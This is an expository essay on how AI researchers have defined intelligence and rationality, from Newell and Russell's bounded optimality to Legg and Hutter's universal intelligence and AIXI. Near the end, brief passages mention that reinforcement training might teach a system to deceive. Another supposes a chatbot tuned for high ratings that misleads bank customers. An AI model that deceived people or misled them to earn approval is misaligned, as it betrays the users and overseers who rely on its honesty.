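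An early example of that method is his Advice Taker, a hypothetical program he described in 1958 that would store facts about the world as logical sentences and deduce from them what to do. Russell and Norvig recount one of his examples, a plan for driving to the airport to catch a plane. The underlying rule was that an agent should take any action it believes is guaranteed to achieve one of its goals. Russell and Subramanian think this rule was the nearest thing early AI had to a theoretical foundation.

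Allen Newell gave the rule its best-known form in *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980), a presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence that was published in a journal in 1982. He argued that an observer can describe a system by what it knows and wants, without describing its program or circuits. To predict behaviour from such a description, the observer needs a law, which Newell called the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that some action will bring about one of its goals, it will choose that action. People constantly rely on this principle. If a friend knows where the restaurant is and has promised to come, they expect her to arrive, without needing a theory of her brain.

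### From goals to expected utility

Newell noted that his principle has no notion of "optimal or best". If two actions both lead to a goal, the principle permits either. He added that an agent with two goals should prefer an action that achieves both, but sometimes no such action exists. He illustrated this with Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a princess signals to her lover which of two doors to open. One door hides a tiger that will kill him, and the other hides her rival, whom he will marry. An observer who knew everything the princess knew could not use the principle to work out which door she chose.

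The computer scientist Jon Doyle thought this gap was serious. In *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (1992), he objected that the principle ignores how different goals compare and how different methods of reaching them compare. He accepted that it accurately described most AI systems of the time, but he considered this a fault in those systems. Newell knew that economists had a fuller theory, but it assumes that the agent already has preferences over every combination of outcomes. Newell thought that making this assumption meant giving up on explaining how knowledge of the world connects goals with actions.

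The trip to the airport shows what the fuller theory adds. Suppose catching the plane is worth 100 points to a traveller. Leaving two hours before the flight gives a 95% chance of catching it. Leaving the night before raises the chance to 99%, but spending the night on an airport bench subtracts 20 points. Neither plan guarantees success, so an agent that acts only on guarantees has no reason to choose either. The expected utility is 95 for leaving two hours before and 79 for leaving the night before, so the traveller should leave two hours before.

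Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, gives the same two reasons for preferring expected utility to a simple goal. Success is not guaranteed in the real world, and an agent has to make trade-offs, such as weighing reaching a destination against the risk of dying on the way.

### What researchers built and taught

The second edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook (2003) defines a rational agent as one that acts to achieve the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome. Course slides from Simon Fraser University (2021) teach a longer version. The agent should select, for every sequence of observations it might receive, the action it expects to maximise its performance measure, given those observations and its built-in knowledge. The slides add that a rational agent need not know everything, and give the example of a card player who cannot see the other hands.

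This definition gave teachers a way to organise the subject. In 1980 Newell wrote that researchers pictured their field partly as a set of tasks, such as theorem proving and medical diagnosis, and partly as a list of components, such as perception and memory. Russell and Norvig instead present each ability as something that helps an agent act well. For example, an agent needs vision to find out what its actions might achieve. More than 600 universities and colleges had adopted the first edition of their textbook by the time the second came out, although that figure does not measure the book's effect on research.

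The effect on what people built is clearest in expert systems, programs that give specialist advice. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, diagnosed blood infections with about 450 rules. Its developers got the rules largely by interviewing experts and represented uncertainty with numbers that seemed to fit how doctors weigh evidence. In the 1980s Eric Horvitz and David Heckerman promoted "normative" expert systems, which follow the laws of probability and decision theory rather than try to reproduce an expert's reasoning. Microsoft later put several in Windows to diagnose computer faults.

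Russell and Norvig describe a medical program of this kind that diagnosed lymph-node diseases. A leading specialist scoffed at its answer in an especially difficult case. The program then displayed the factors that had most influenced the diagnosis and explained how several symptoms interacted, and the specialist eventually agreed. A developer who wanted to copy the specialist would have treated the original disagreement as an error in the program.

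Researchers could aim at rational decisions under uncertainty partly because they had acquired a practical way to compute the probabilities, and not just a new definition. Russell recalls that people at Stanford in the 1980s argued that nobody could use probability to build expert systems. Judea Pearl's 1988 book on Bayesian networks convinced him that they were wrong. These networks record which facts directly influence which others, and this often makes the calculations manageable.

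The textbook also warned that perfect rationality is not feasible in complicated environments because the computation takes too long. Russell and Norvig adopted it only as a starting point for analysis. When the textbook appeared, Russell had already spent years looking for a standard that a real machine could meet. He later rejected the fixed objective as well.

### Four standards and a chess clock

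Russell complained that a field devoted to building perfect utility maximisers would never make progress. Nobody can do the required calculation even for chess, where the rules are known and both players can see the whole board. In 1995 he and Subramanian compared four standards that researchers might adopt, using the example of a personal computer playing human grandmasters under tournament rules, where a player who runs out of time loses.

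Perfect rationality means taking, at every instant, the action with the highest expected utility given the information so far. In a timed game, a perfectly rational player need not know its opponent's plans, but it must never lose anything because of the time it takes to think. Any program on a real computer uses up time while it calculates a move, so perfect rationality describes ideal play but gives designers a goal that no program can reach.

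To be calculatively rational, a program only needs to eventually find the choice that was best when it started computing. A game-playing program can meet this standard by following every line of play to the end of the game. It would find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on time before making it. According to Russell and Subramanian, AI researchers usually designed programs of this sort first and then looked for ways to speed them up. They suspected that such designs were a poor starting point for making good decisions quickly, though they admitted they had no proof.

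Metalevel rationality takes thinking time into account. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a version of it in 1971 under the name "type II rationality". On each turn, a game-playing program picks the best combination of calculations and move, so it examines exactly those positions that lead to the best move it can find before the time limit. Human players do something similar when they ignore obviously bad replies. But choosing which positions to examine is also a calculation, and it is often harder than choosing the move. If that calculation must also be taken into account, the program needs another method for deciding how to choose the positions, and so on.

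Russell rejected full metalevel rationality as a standard but kept a simplified form of it as a technique. A program using it estimates how much each further calculation is likely to improve its decision and does the most valuable ones first. He reports that this works very well for controlling search in game-playing programs.

He and Subramanian preferred a standard called bounded optimality. The designer considers all the programs the computer could run and asks which would win the most points on average in real, timed games. Time the program spends choosing a move, or deciding what to think about, comes off its clock and affects its results. Because the designer compares only programs the computer can run, at least one of them must meet the standard.

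### The best program instead of the best action

Russell and Subramanian wrote both the ideal and their alternative as formulas. Let **E** be the set of environments the agent may face, with a probability for each. The perfectly rational agent follows the policy

f_opt = argmax over f of V(f, **E**),

where V is expected utility, f ranges over every possible policy, and "argmax" means whichever choice makes V largest. Nothing in this formula refers to a computer. Now let M be a particular machine and L_M the set of programs it can run. The bounded-optimal program is

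l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, **E**).

The designer now chooses among programs, and each program's score includes whatever happens in the world while the program is still running. A policy may be computable, meaning that some program would eventually produce the right actions, but still be impossible for M to carry out in time. Unlike the first formula, the second excludes such policies.

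A bounded-optimal program always exists because a machine with finite memory can hold only a finite number of different programs. In Russell and Subramanian's example, a computer has 8 megabytes of program memory, or 2²⁶ bits, so it can hold any one of 2 to the power of 2²⁶ programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Only a tiny fraction of those programs play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected results. This proves that the goal is attainable but does not help anyone find the program, which Russell and Subramanian had not identified.

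The utility function in these formulas is the designer's. It defines the problem, and the optimal program need not represent it. A chess program could be bounded-optimal without storing the information that winning is good, provided that its moves win games.

The result also depends on the choice of **E**. If the environments consist only of chess games against a particular group of grandmasters, the best program may exploit those players' habits and be useless at everything else. A program can therefore be boundedly optimal and still very narrow. To capture general intelligence, the definition has to include a broad range of environments and specify how likely each one is.

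### Three procedures and an unknown deadline

Russell and Subramanian found bounded-optimal programs for much simpler machines. In one example, a machine has three procedures for the same task. The first takes 2 seconds and gives an answer of quality 0.2, where quality is the expected reward for acting on the answer. The second takes 5 seconds and gives an answer of quality 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and gives one of quality 0.7. The machine runs one procedure at a time, and an interrupted procedure gives no answer.

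A deadline arrives at some moment between 0 and 10 seconds, with every moment equally likely. The machine then acts on the best answer it has completed. If it runs all three procedures in order, the first finishes after 2 seconds and the second after 7. The third would need until 14 seconds, so it never finishes. The deadline has a 20% chance of coming before any answer is ready, a 50% chance of coming between 2 and 7 seconds, when the best answer is worth 0.2, and a 30% chance of coming later, when the best answer is worth 0.5. The expected reward is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

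The same method gives the scores of the alternatives:

| Program | Calculation | Expected reward |
|---|---|---:|
| First only | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Second only | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Third only | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| First, then second | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| First, then third | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Second, then third | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| All three in order | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.25 |

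The third procedure gives the best answer, but it finishes before the deadline only 30% of the time and scores 0.21. A program that gives a worse answer does better on average, though a designer who cared only about the quality of the final choice would always run the third procedure.

Four of the programs in the table tie at 0.25, so more than one program can satisfy the definition. Running the first procedure before the second gives the machine something to act on if the deadline comes early, which adds 0.10 to the expected reward. It also delays the second procedure by two seconds, which subtracts the same amount. The tie depends on these particular numbers. If the first procedure's quality were 0.3, running it before the second would score 0.30 and beat running the second alone.

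On a machine twice as fast, every procedure takes half as long. The third procedure alone now scores 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455, the highest score any sequence can reach, while the second alone scores only 0.375. Because changing the hardware can reverse the ranking, no program is bounded-optimal in itself. The ranking also depends on the deadline. If the designer of the original machine knew that the deadline would always come at 8 seconds, the third procedure would be the right choice and would earn 0.7 every time.

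Russell and Subramanian applied the same reasoning to a simulated mail sorter, which has to read the address on each letter before the next one arrives. They assumed a set of 40 neural networks in which the slower ones were more accurate. Letters arrived at random intervals, and the sorter performed best at about six a minute. At that rate, the optimal sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. It also coped better when the gaps between letters became more irregular. The improvement is modest, but they proved that no other sequence of those networks would do better.

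The obvious objection to bounded optimality is that it moves the impossible calculation from the machine to its designer, who must search through an astronomical number of programs. But the designer only has to search once, before play begins, and the resulting program can play any number of games. Even so, Russell and Subramanian conceded that the strict standard was probably too difficult to meet for anything much more complicated than their examples.

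They therefore proposed a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well as any other program on the original machine, once the problems are complex enough. They also showed how to build such a program without knowing the pattern of deadlines in advance, provided that something signals when time is up. The constructed program first runs the best program for a very short deadline, then the best for a deadline twice as long, and keeps doubling the deadline. In the three-procedure example, it does better than the bounded-optimal program if its machine is four times as fast.

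For a task like chess, the strict definition is most useful for comparing programs. If two programs run on the same computer, the one that wins more points is closer to bounded optimality, even though nobody knows how far either is from the best possible program.

### Good enough, and as good as possible

Herbert Simon had raised the problem of limited thinking time in economics decades earlier. Economists assumed that people and firms choose the best option, but Simon pointed out that they have neither the time nor the computing power to find it. He proposed that they satisfice, taking the first option that meets a preset "aspiration level". Someone selling a house might decide on an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics for this work, which described real decisions better than models of perfect choice did.

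Satisficing gives an agent a rule for when to stop thinking, but doesn't specify how to set the aspiration level. In the three-procedure example, a satisficer might try the quickest procedure first and continue until an answer is good enough. With an aspiration level of 0.2, it stops after the first procedure and scores 0.16. With a level of 0.5, it goes on to the second and scores 0.25, the highest score any program can achieve. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that researchers had calculated the best level for some problems, but object that these calculations took the rest of the agent's design as fixed. Bounded optimality allows the designer to change the whole design.

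Psychologists have since used bounded optimality to explain human errors. In well-known experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people broke the rules of probability and expected utility. An essay on Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, suggests that such studies may compare people with the wrong standard. Someone who sees a pedestrian in the path of a car has only a few seconds to decide, so a perfect decision that takes longer is useless.

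Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues call this approach resource-rational analysis. They have applied it to anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to the number they start from. If people improve an estimate in small steps, and each step takes time and helps less than the last, a sensible person will stop before removing the whole error. This account predicts that people will move further from the starting number when the penalty for errors is high, and less far when the penalty for taking time is high. Lieder and Griffiths, with Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman, confirmed both predictions in two experiments, published in 2018, that varied the two penalties independently.

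The predictions matter because a researcher could excuse almost any mistake by inventing a suitable limitation afterwards. Russell says only that "if you make enough assumptions" you can show that human mistakes come from a well-designed program on limited hardware. The anchoring experiments are more persuasive because their results could have contradicted the theory, but they concern only one bias.

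If this account of human error is right, it gives AI researchers another reason not to copy people. The best program for a brain depends on what brains do slowly and what they forget. A computer has different limits, so its best program should make different mistakes.

### Whether limited resources belong in the definition

Philosophers disagree about whether cognitive limits should affect standards of rationality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes two responses. Some theorists regard the limits as irrelevant, since people's failure to meet a standard does not make the standard wrong. Others rely on the principle that "ought" implies "can", so it makes no sense to say that people ought to have taken the best action if nobody is able to calculate it.

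AI researchers have also disagreed about whether a definition of intelligence should mention limited resources. Wang makes insufficient resources central to his definition, as the condition under which a system has to adapt. Legg and Hutter call this kind of addition superfluous or wrong. They argue that if limited computation is unavoidable, every real agent is already subject to it and a definition need not mention it. If it is avoidable, somebody might one day build enormously more powerful computers, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they used so much computation.

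The second part of the argument is a convincing objection to dividing a score by the computing power behind it. In the three-procedure example, the fast machine can earn at most 0.455 and the slow machine at most 0.25. Most people would say the fast machine is better at the task, even if both run the best program they can. Bounded optimality does not measure this difference, since a thermostat with the best possible program for its chip satisfies the definition as fully as a supercomputer with the best program for its hardware.

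The claim that resource limits are superfluous holds only if time passes in the test while the agent computes. The airport traveller who takes a week to choose a departure time misses the plane, which counts as a failure on any measure of success. But in Legg and Hutter's formal setup, the agent and environment take turns, so the environment does not change until the agent acts, however long the agent takes to compute its action. An agent that would need longer than the age of the universe to choose its first move is not penalized. Leaving out resources therefore greatly affects which agents score highest in that setting.

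Much of the disagreement disappears once the purpose is clear, because different purposes can use different definitions. Someone comparing the capability of two machines should look at their results under realistic time limits and need not adjust for the size of the computer. A designer writing a program for a given computer needs a standard that takes the computer as fixed, which Russell's definition provides. Both also need to know how much computation a published score required, because many current language models answer hard questions better when they can compute for longer.

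McCarthy cared about resources for a different reason. He thought that when a computer needs a great deal of computation to match people, its designers do not yet understand the task. By his account, a brute-force program had to examine about 200 million positions a second to beat a world chess champion, far more than any person considers. He compared the competition between chess programs to geneticists breeding fruit flies to race them. He also believed that the computers of the 1970s would have been fast enough for intelligence if people had known how to program them. Progress since then has depended heavily on faster machines, which is evidence against his view, though somebody may yet discover a method that needs much less computation.

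### Objectives in law

Governments later adopted part of this vocabulary to define AI for policy and regulation. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) described an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". This description builds on the idea of a system that perceives its environment and acts on it, which the OECD's expert group took from Russell and Norvig's textbook. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act also referred to "human-defined objectives".

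In 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system to say that it infers from its input how to generate outputs, including content, "for explicit or implicit objectives". The definition no longer requires people to have defined those objectives. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses the same phrase. The OECD's explanation gives the example of a driving system with a rule to stop at red lights. The rule serves objectives such as obeying the law and avoiding accidents, although neither appears in it. A system can also pick up an objective from its training data, as a language model does when it learns to produce plausible replies.

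The change made the definition fit modern systems better, but it also made the word "objectives" less useful for deciding what counts as AI, because almost any program, including a payroll spreadsheet, serves some implicit objective. The EU's definition distinguishes AI from ordinary software mainly through the word "infers", and the Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

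Neither definition requires a system to achieve its objectives well. Russell and Norvig wanted a standard for good design, but a regulator also has to cover bad designs, such as a recruitment program that reliably rejects the best candidates. Under the AI Act, a system's objectives may also differ from its intended purpose. To give customers accurate information, a bank might buy a chatbot that its developer trained to produce replies people rate highly. The chatbot could do very well by the developer's measure and still mislead customers.

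## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Russell and Subramanian let the designer choose the environments in which a program should do well. Legg and Hutter wanted to measure intelligence in general, so they included every environment a computer could simulate and assigned fixed weights that favor simpler ones. Their score, universal intelligence, is an agent's weighted expected reward across all these environments. They started from what psychologists had written about human intelligence and turned it into mathematics piece by piece.

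### One sentence from ten definitions

Legg and Hutter began with ten definitions of human intelligence. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, emphasised good sense and adapting to circumstances. W. F. Dearborn defined intelligence as the capacity to learn or profit by experience, and W. V. Bingham defined it as the ability to solve new problems. David Wechsler, whose tests are still widely used, said it involved acting purposefully, thinking rationally and dealing effectively with the environment.

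All ten definitions describe an individual dealing with something outside itself. They also imply that the individual can succeed or fail, which requires a goal, though they don't specify one. Their emphasis on learning and adapting suggests that the individual doesn't fully know its environment in advance and must cope with a range of possibilities. Legg and Hutter therefore summarised intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

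The summary fits the ten definitions well partly because Legg and Hutter chose ten that took a similar view. Other definitions needed more interpretation. For example, a statement signed by 52 experts lists particular abilities, such as reasoning, planning and abstract thinking. Legg and Hutter consider intelligence to be the effect of such abilities, because a machine might succeed with abilities that people lack.

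Herbert Woodrow's definition of intelligence, "the capacity to acquire capacity", raises the question of whether a young child, who learns quickly but knows little, is as intelligent as an adult. An agent may solve a problem immediately just from experience, or eventually just by trying every possible answer, so Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence is the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows. Their measure penalises an agent for needing many rounds to learn, but not for computing for a long time between actions.

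### How the agent gets its goal

The summary sentence mentions an agent, environments and goals. In the formal version, the agent's policy, π, gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. The agent could be a program or a person pressing buttons. The environment, μ, gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. If the coins are fair, for example, μ gives a probability of one half to a reward of 1 after the agent guesses one head.

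Legg and Hutter considered three ways of giving the agent a goal. A designer could build the goal in, but then each agent would have only one. A tester could explain the goal in words, but they thought that understanding language was "too strong an assumption" to make about agents in general. They noted that even a dog or a cat does not learn much from an explanation.

Legg and Hutter chose the third way, which psychologists use with animals. A researcher who wants a rat to solve a maze cannot describe the task to it, but can put food at the exit. Someone testing a machine likewise sets the task by deciding what earns reward, and the agent tries to collect as much as it can. This is the standard framework of reinforcement learning, and by adopting it they turned "achieving goals" into "maximising reward".

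### A limit on total reward

An agent that earns 0.5 in every round forever and one that earns 0.9 both collect an infinite total, so adding up rewards cannot show which is better. Discounting fixes this, but Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition of intelligence, not a different one for every discount rate γ. They considered a discount that makes an agent look further ahead as it gets older, since people of a given age seldom plan for more than about that many years again. In the end they chose something simpler and included only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. An agent's success in an environment is then its expected total reward,

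V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1,

where E stands for the expected value and r₁ is the reward in the first round.

The Two Coins Game breaks this rule because it pays a dollar for every correct guess, forever. A version would satisfy the rule if it paid half a dollar for a correct guess in the first round, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on. With fair coins, a player who always guessed one head would expect to win 50 cents in total. A player who spent three rounds working out what to do would miss seven eighths of the available money.

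In other environments, exploring early loses less reward. One might pay a tenth of a cent for each correct guess over a thousand rounds, so a player would lose little by exploring for the first three. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) points out that the environments include every possible preference between early and late reward. Researchers therefore no longer have to choose γ, but how much patience counts depends on the weight given to each environment.

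### Why simpler environments count more

Legg and Hutter included every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a program could calculate. Such an environment can still be random, since a program can calculate that a fair coin has a one-half probability of landing heads even though it can't predict the toss. They excluded uncomputable environments because nobody could use a computer to test an agent in one, and because most of them would have little structure to learn. They also argued that no known law of physics is uncomputable, so the real world is probably computable too.

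There are infinitely many computable environments, so if they all had the same positive weight, the weights would add up to infinity. Some environments therefore have to count more than others. Legg and Hutter based the weights on Occam's razor, the principle that when several hypotheses fit the data, the simplest is preferable.

Intelligence tests already reward people for using this principle. For example, people asked for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 are expected to answer 10, following the rule 2k. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but examiners would mark its next value, 58, as wrong.

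Following the simplest pattern can still be a mistake. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers yes gets the note, and one who answers no loses it. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player will answer yes every time, but the questioner secretly plans to shoot the player for saying yes in the 13th round. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Yes is still the more intelligent answer given what the player knows, so a good measure of intelligence should reward sensible choices on average, even if they sometimes fail.

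Legg and Hutter quantified Occam's razor using Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list of results can reproduce them. A program can also describe an environment, so every computable environment μ has a complexity, K(μ).

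Program lengths depend on the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. Switching to another machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes the new machine simulate the old one. Legg and Hutter expected this number to be small for reasonable machines, though they acknowledged that the choice of machine could change which of two agents scores higher.

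Each environment gets a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), so every additional bit of complexity halves its weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long counts 1,024 times as much as one whose shortest program is 20 bits long. The weight is the probability of writing the environment's shortest program by tossing a coin for each bit. The reference machine uses a code in which no program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to no more than 1.

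A complex environment need not be difficult. An elaborate simulated world might give the full reward whatever the agent does, so an agent that does nothing would succeed as well as any other. Legg and Hutter weighted environments by complexity because Occam's razor concerns which hypotheses are likely to be true, regardless of how hard it is to use them to gain reward. In his thesis, Legg allowed that the alternative of weighting an environment by the complexity of its simplest good solution might have some merit.

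### The formula and a small example

Legg and Hutter write the universal intelligence of an agent with policy π as Υ(π), using the Greek capital upsilon:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every computable environment μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. To calculate the score, one would multiply the agent's expected total reward in each environment by that environment's weight, then add up the results. The score lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on how other agents perform. An IQ, by contrast, compares a person with others of the same age, and a similar scale for machines would shift whenever the technology improved.

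Suppose only three environments existed, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A specialist earns the maximum reward in the most complex one and very little in the others, while a generalist does fairly well in all three.

| | 2 bits | 3 bits | 5 bits | Universal intelligence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weight | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/32 | |
| Specialist's expected reward | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| Generalist's expected reward | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

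The specialist scores 0.1/4 + 0.1/8 + 1/32, or about 0.07. The generalist scores 0.6/4 + 0.6/8 + 0.6/32, or about 0.24.

The generalist would also score higher on a plain average, by 0.6 to 0.4. The weights matter more for an agent that earns 0.3 in the simplest environment and nothing in the other two. Its plain average is 0.1, a quarter of the specialist's, but its universal intelligence is 0.075, slightly higher than the specialist's 0.069.

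A developer who wanted to raise the generalist's score would start with the simplest environment, where earning another 0.1 would add 0.025 to the score. The same improvement in the most complex environment would add only 0.003. Tasks that people care about could add far less. If the shortest program for chess took 1,000 bits, perfect play could add at most 2^(−1000), a decimal with about 300 zeros after the point.

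### From random guessing to planning ahead

No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every object, so Legg and Hutter could not compute real scores. Instead, they argued informally about which agents would score higher.

An agent that acts at random has the lowest universal intelligence of any agent that does not act to reduce its own reward. It gets some reward in environments that give it regardless of the agent's actions, but it cannot exploit even the simplest pattern. Deep Blue also scores very low because it gets high reward in the chess environment, which has a tiny weight, and little in any other.

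In his thesis, Legg compares Deep Blue with a program that can only learn to predict an endless row of zeros or ones. The predictor has the higher universal intelligence because the environments it can handle are so simple. Legg admits the result is counterintuitive, but says such cases arise only with artificial constructions like chess computers. Any person who can play chess can also predict a row of zeros. He concludes that, by the standard of universal intelligence, AI went backwards when researchers turned from simple but general programs to narrow ones.

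Legg and Hutter then describe three simple learners, each an extension of the one before. The most basic keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward came next. It takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. Legg and Hutter rank it above the random agent and Deep Blue because almost every environment has some pattern it can use.

This basic learner fails in an environment that gives a reward only when the agent alternates between "up" and "down", because its table does not include its own previous action. A learner that keeps statistics on the last two rounds can discover the pattern.

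But this learner still considers only the next reward, which is a disadvantage on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a reward of 1/32 in the first round and 1/64 in the second, or about 0.05 in total. Climbing gives no reward in the first round, but the agent then slides down and receives 1/4 in the second. The shortsighted learner rests, except when it happens to climb at random. A learner that adds up the rewards it expects over the next two rounds will climb.

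The measure ranks these learners in the order most people would expect, which counts in its favour. But almost any average over many different environments would rank them the same way. Ranking Deep Blue below a program that predicts zeros is more distinctive, since it depends on giving so much weight to simplicity.

Legg and Hutter did not know how high humans would score on their measure of universal intelligence. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses, so they wondered whether people might not score that high compared with some machine-learning algorithms. This would be odd, because they derived the measure from definitions of human intelligence.

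### AIXI

AIXI, Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent, has the highest universal intelligence. It extends a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. To predict the next symbol in a sequence, Solomonoff's method combines the predictions of every program that could have produced the sequence so far, giving shorter programs more weight. The method only predicts, so it has no influence on what happens next. Around 2000 Hutter combined it with decision theory to define an agent that acts.

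AIXI first gives every computable environment a probability based on the weight 2^(−K(μ)). After each round, it adjusts these probabilities based on how well each environment explains what has happened. It then considers every possible course of future actions and responses, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

Suppose again that only the environments of 2, 3 and 5 bits exist. Before AIXI observes anything, their weights give odds of 8 to 4 to 1. It then makes an observation that is impossible in the 2-bit environment and equally likely in the other two. This leaves odds of 4 to 1, so AIXI gives the 3-bit environment a probability of 80% and the 5-bit environment 20%.

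If AIXI has one action left, it only needs to compare the expected immediate rewards. Pressing a left-hand button would earn 0.5 in the 3-bit environment and nothing in the 5-bit one, for an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Pressing a right-hand button would earn nothing in the 3-bit environment and 1 in the 5-bit one, for an expected reward of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. AIXI therefore presses the left button. If it had more actions left, it would also consider what each button might reveal about the environment.

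AIXI is what Russell and Subramanian call a perfectly rational agent, for the case where the environments include every computable one and simpler ones are more probable. It has the highest universal intelligence because it chooses its actions using the same weights that the measure uses to score them. Hutter defined AIXI first, and he and Legg derived the measure from that work. Legg describes the measure as in some sense the "dual" of the agent. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent or that the measure is right.

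Hutter's theorems are better evidence. He proved that if a single agent can eventually learn to perform as well as possible in every environment in a class, a version of AIXI designed for that class will do so too. Legg showed that such classes include many standard problems, such as classification and repeated games. He also cautioned that such results concern only the long run and do not show how quickly the agent learns.

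Nobody can build AIXI, because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which cannot be computed. Even if it could be, working through every possible future would be impossible in practice. Researchers had tried to scale AIXI down, but according to Legg, none of their methods had become a practical algorithm in mainstream use by 2008. A bounded-optimal program is also extremely hard to find, but unlike AIXI, at least one always exists that a given computer can run.

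### When the agent can understand instructions

Some critics told Legg and Hutter that they had done little more than describe reinforcement learning. They replied that nobody had combined these ideas before, but accepted that the formula follows fairly directly for anyone who already regards reinforcement learning as the most general framework for AI. The merit of their definition therefore depends largely on whether they were right to represent goals by reward.

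Legg and Hutter concede that an agent's goal is then fixed "in a sense", because the agent always tries to get more reward. A dog in training may likewise want only treats. But the trainer can use treats to teach it many tricks, and a tester can use reward to set an agent many tasks. They argue that the goal is still flexible in this broader sense.

Legg and Hutter show that reward can direct an agent towards many tasks, but their argument doesn't allow for an agent with goals of its own. Sternberg's definition, one of the original ten, concerns what people themselves want to attain. Suppose a player in the Two Coins Game is trying to lose, and learns the coins' bias to guess wrong as often as possible. This player has learned as much as someone who uses the same information to win, but gets a much lower score.

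Explaining a task through reward is also slow. When an animal does badly, the experimenter may not know whether it could not solve the problem or had not yet worked out what the problem was. Legg and Hutter mention this difficulty, which applies equally to machines that learn from reward.

Someone can explain the Two Coins Game to a current language model in a sentence and then ask it to win or to lose. Legg and Hutter thought it too strong to assume that agents can understand goals stated in language, but the assumption is reasonable for these models. It would still exclude insects, most robots and any learning program that does not use language. A measure meant to cover all of these, as theirs was, needs another way to convey goals, such as reward. Researchers who only want to compare language models no longer have this reason to use it.

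Tests that state the goal in instructions still need a way to score the results. In Legg and Hutter's framework, reward informs the agent of its goal and also provides the number that the tester adds up. Instructions can replace reward only in the first role. The tester can keep the score hidden from the agent, as in most tests of language models. Legg and Hutter came close to this arrangement when they wrote that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system to judge the state of the environment, but they included the goal system in the environment for simplicity. A forum post, *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, discusses whether the measure could use utility functions instead of reward.

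The original formula already allows for instructions, because an environment could send them as observations and reward the agent for following them. But an environment that can write English and check whether the agent has obeyed generally needs a long program, so the formula gives it almost no weight. A model could follow every instruction perfectly and barely raise its universal intelligence score. Anyone who considers understanding instructions an important part of intelligence would have to change the weights.

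A language model may understand an instruction and still not follow it. This problem hardly arises in the formal framework, because the score counts only the reward an agent collects. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg said that developers should specify the ethical principles a system ought to follow and then check its reasoning as it works. When Patel asked whether reinforcing good behaviour might also train a system to deceive, Legg agreed that reinforcement has "some dangerous aspects". In 2007 he had used reward because he could not assume that an agent would understand an explanation of its goal. By 2023 he was proposing to state the goal in words, which left the problem of making sure that the system followed it.

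### The measure's influence

Legg and Hutter intended their definition to be a goal for research as well as a description. In *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), they wrote that their informal definition "also describes what we want to achieve in machines".

In his thesis, Legg suggested using the measure to guide artificial evolution, in which a computer repeatedly selects and modifies the best programs in a population. The programs would first face trivial patterns and then gradually harder problems, while still having to solve the easy ones. He did not know how well this would work.

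The measure led to a small body of research on testing. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, investigated whether it was a practical way to evaluate real agents. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) compared AI algorithms with people. But Hutter (2012), reviewing the theory's first ten years in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, remarked that most AI researchers avoided discussing intelligence. The measure still attracts attention from outside computer science. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses it as the leading example of a serious attempt to define intelligence for humans, animals and machines, although it rejects the measure's use of Occam's razor.

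According to a 2023 profile in TIME, Legg met Demis Hassabis in 2009 while both were researchers at University College London. The following year, they and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind with the mission of "solving intelligence" by developing AGI. Hutter, who had supervised Legg's thesis, joined the company in 2019.

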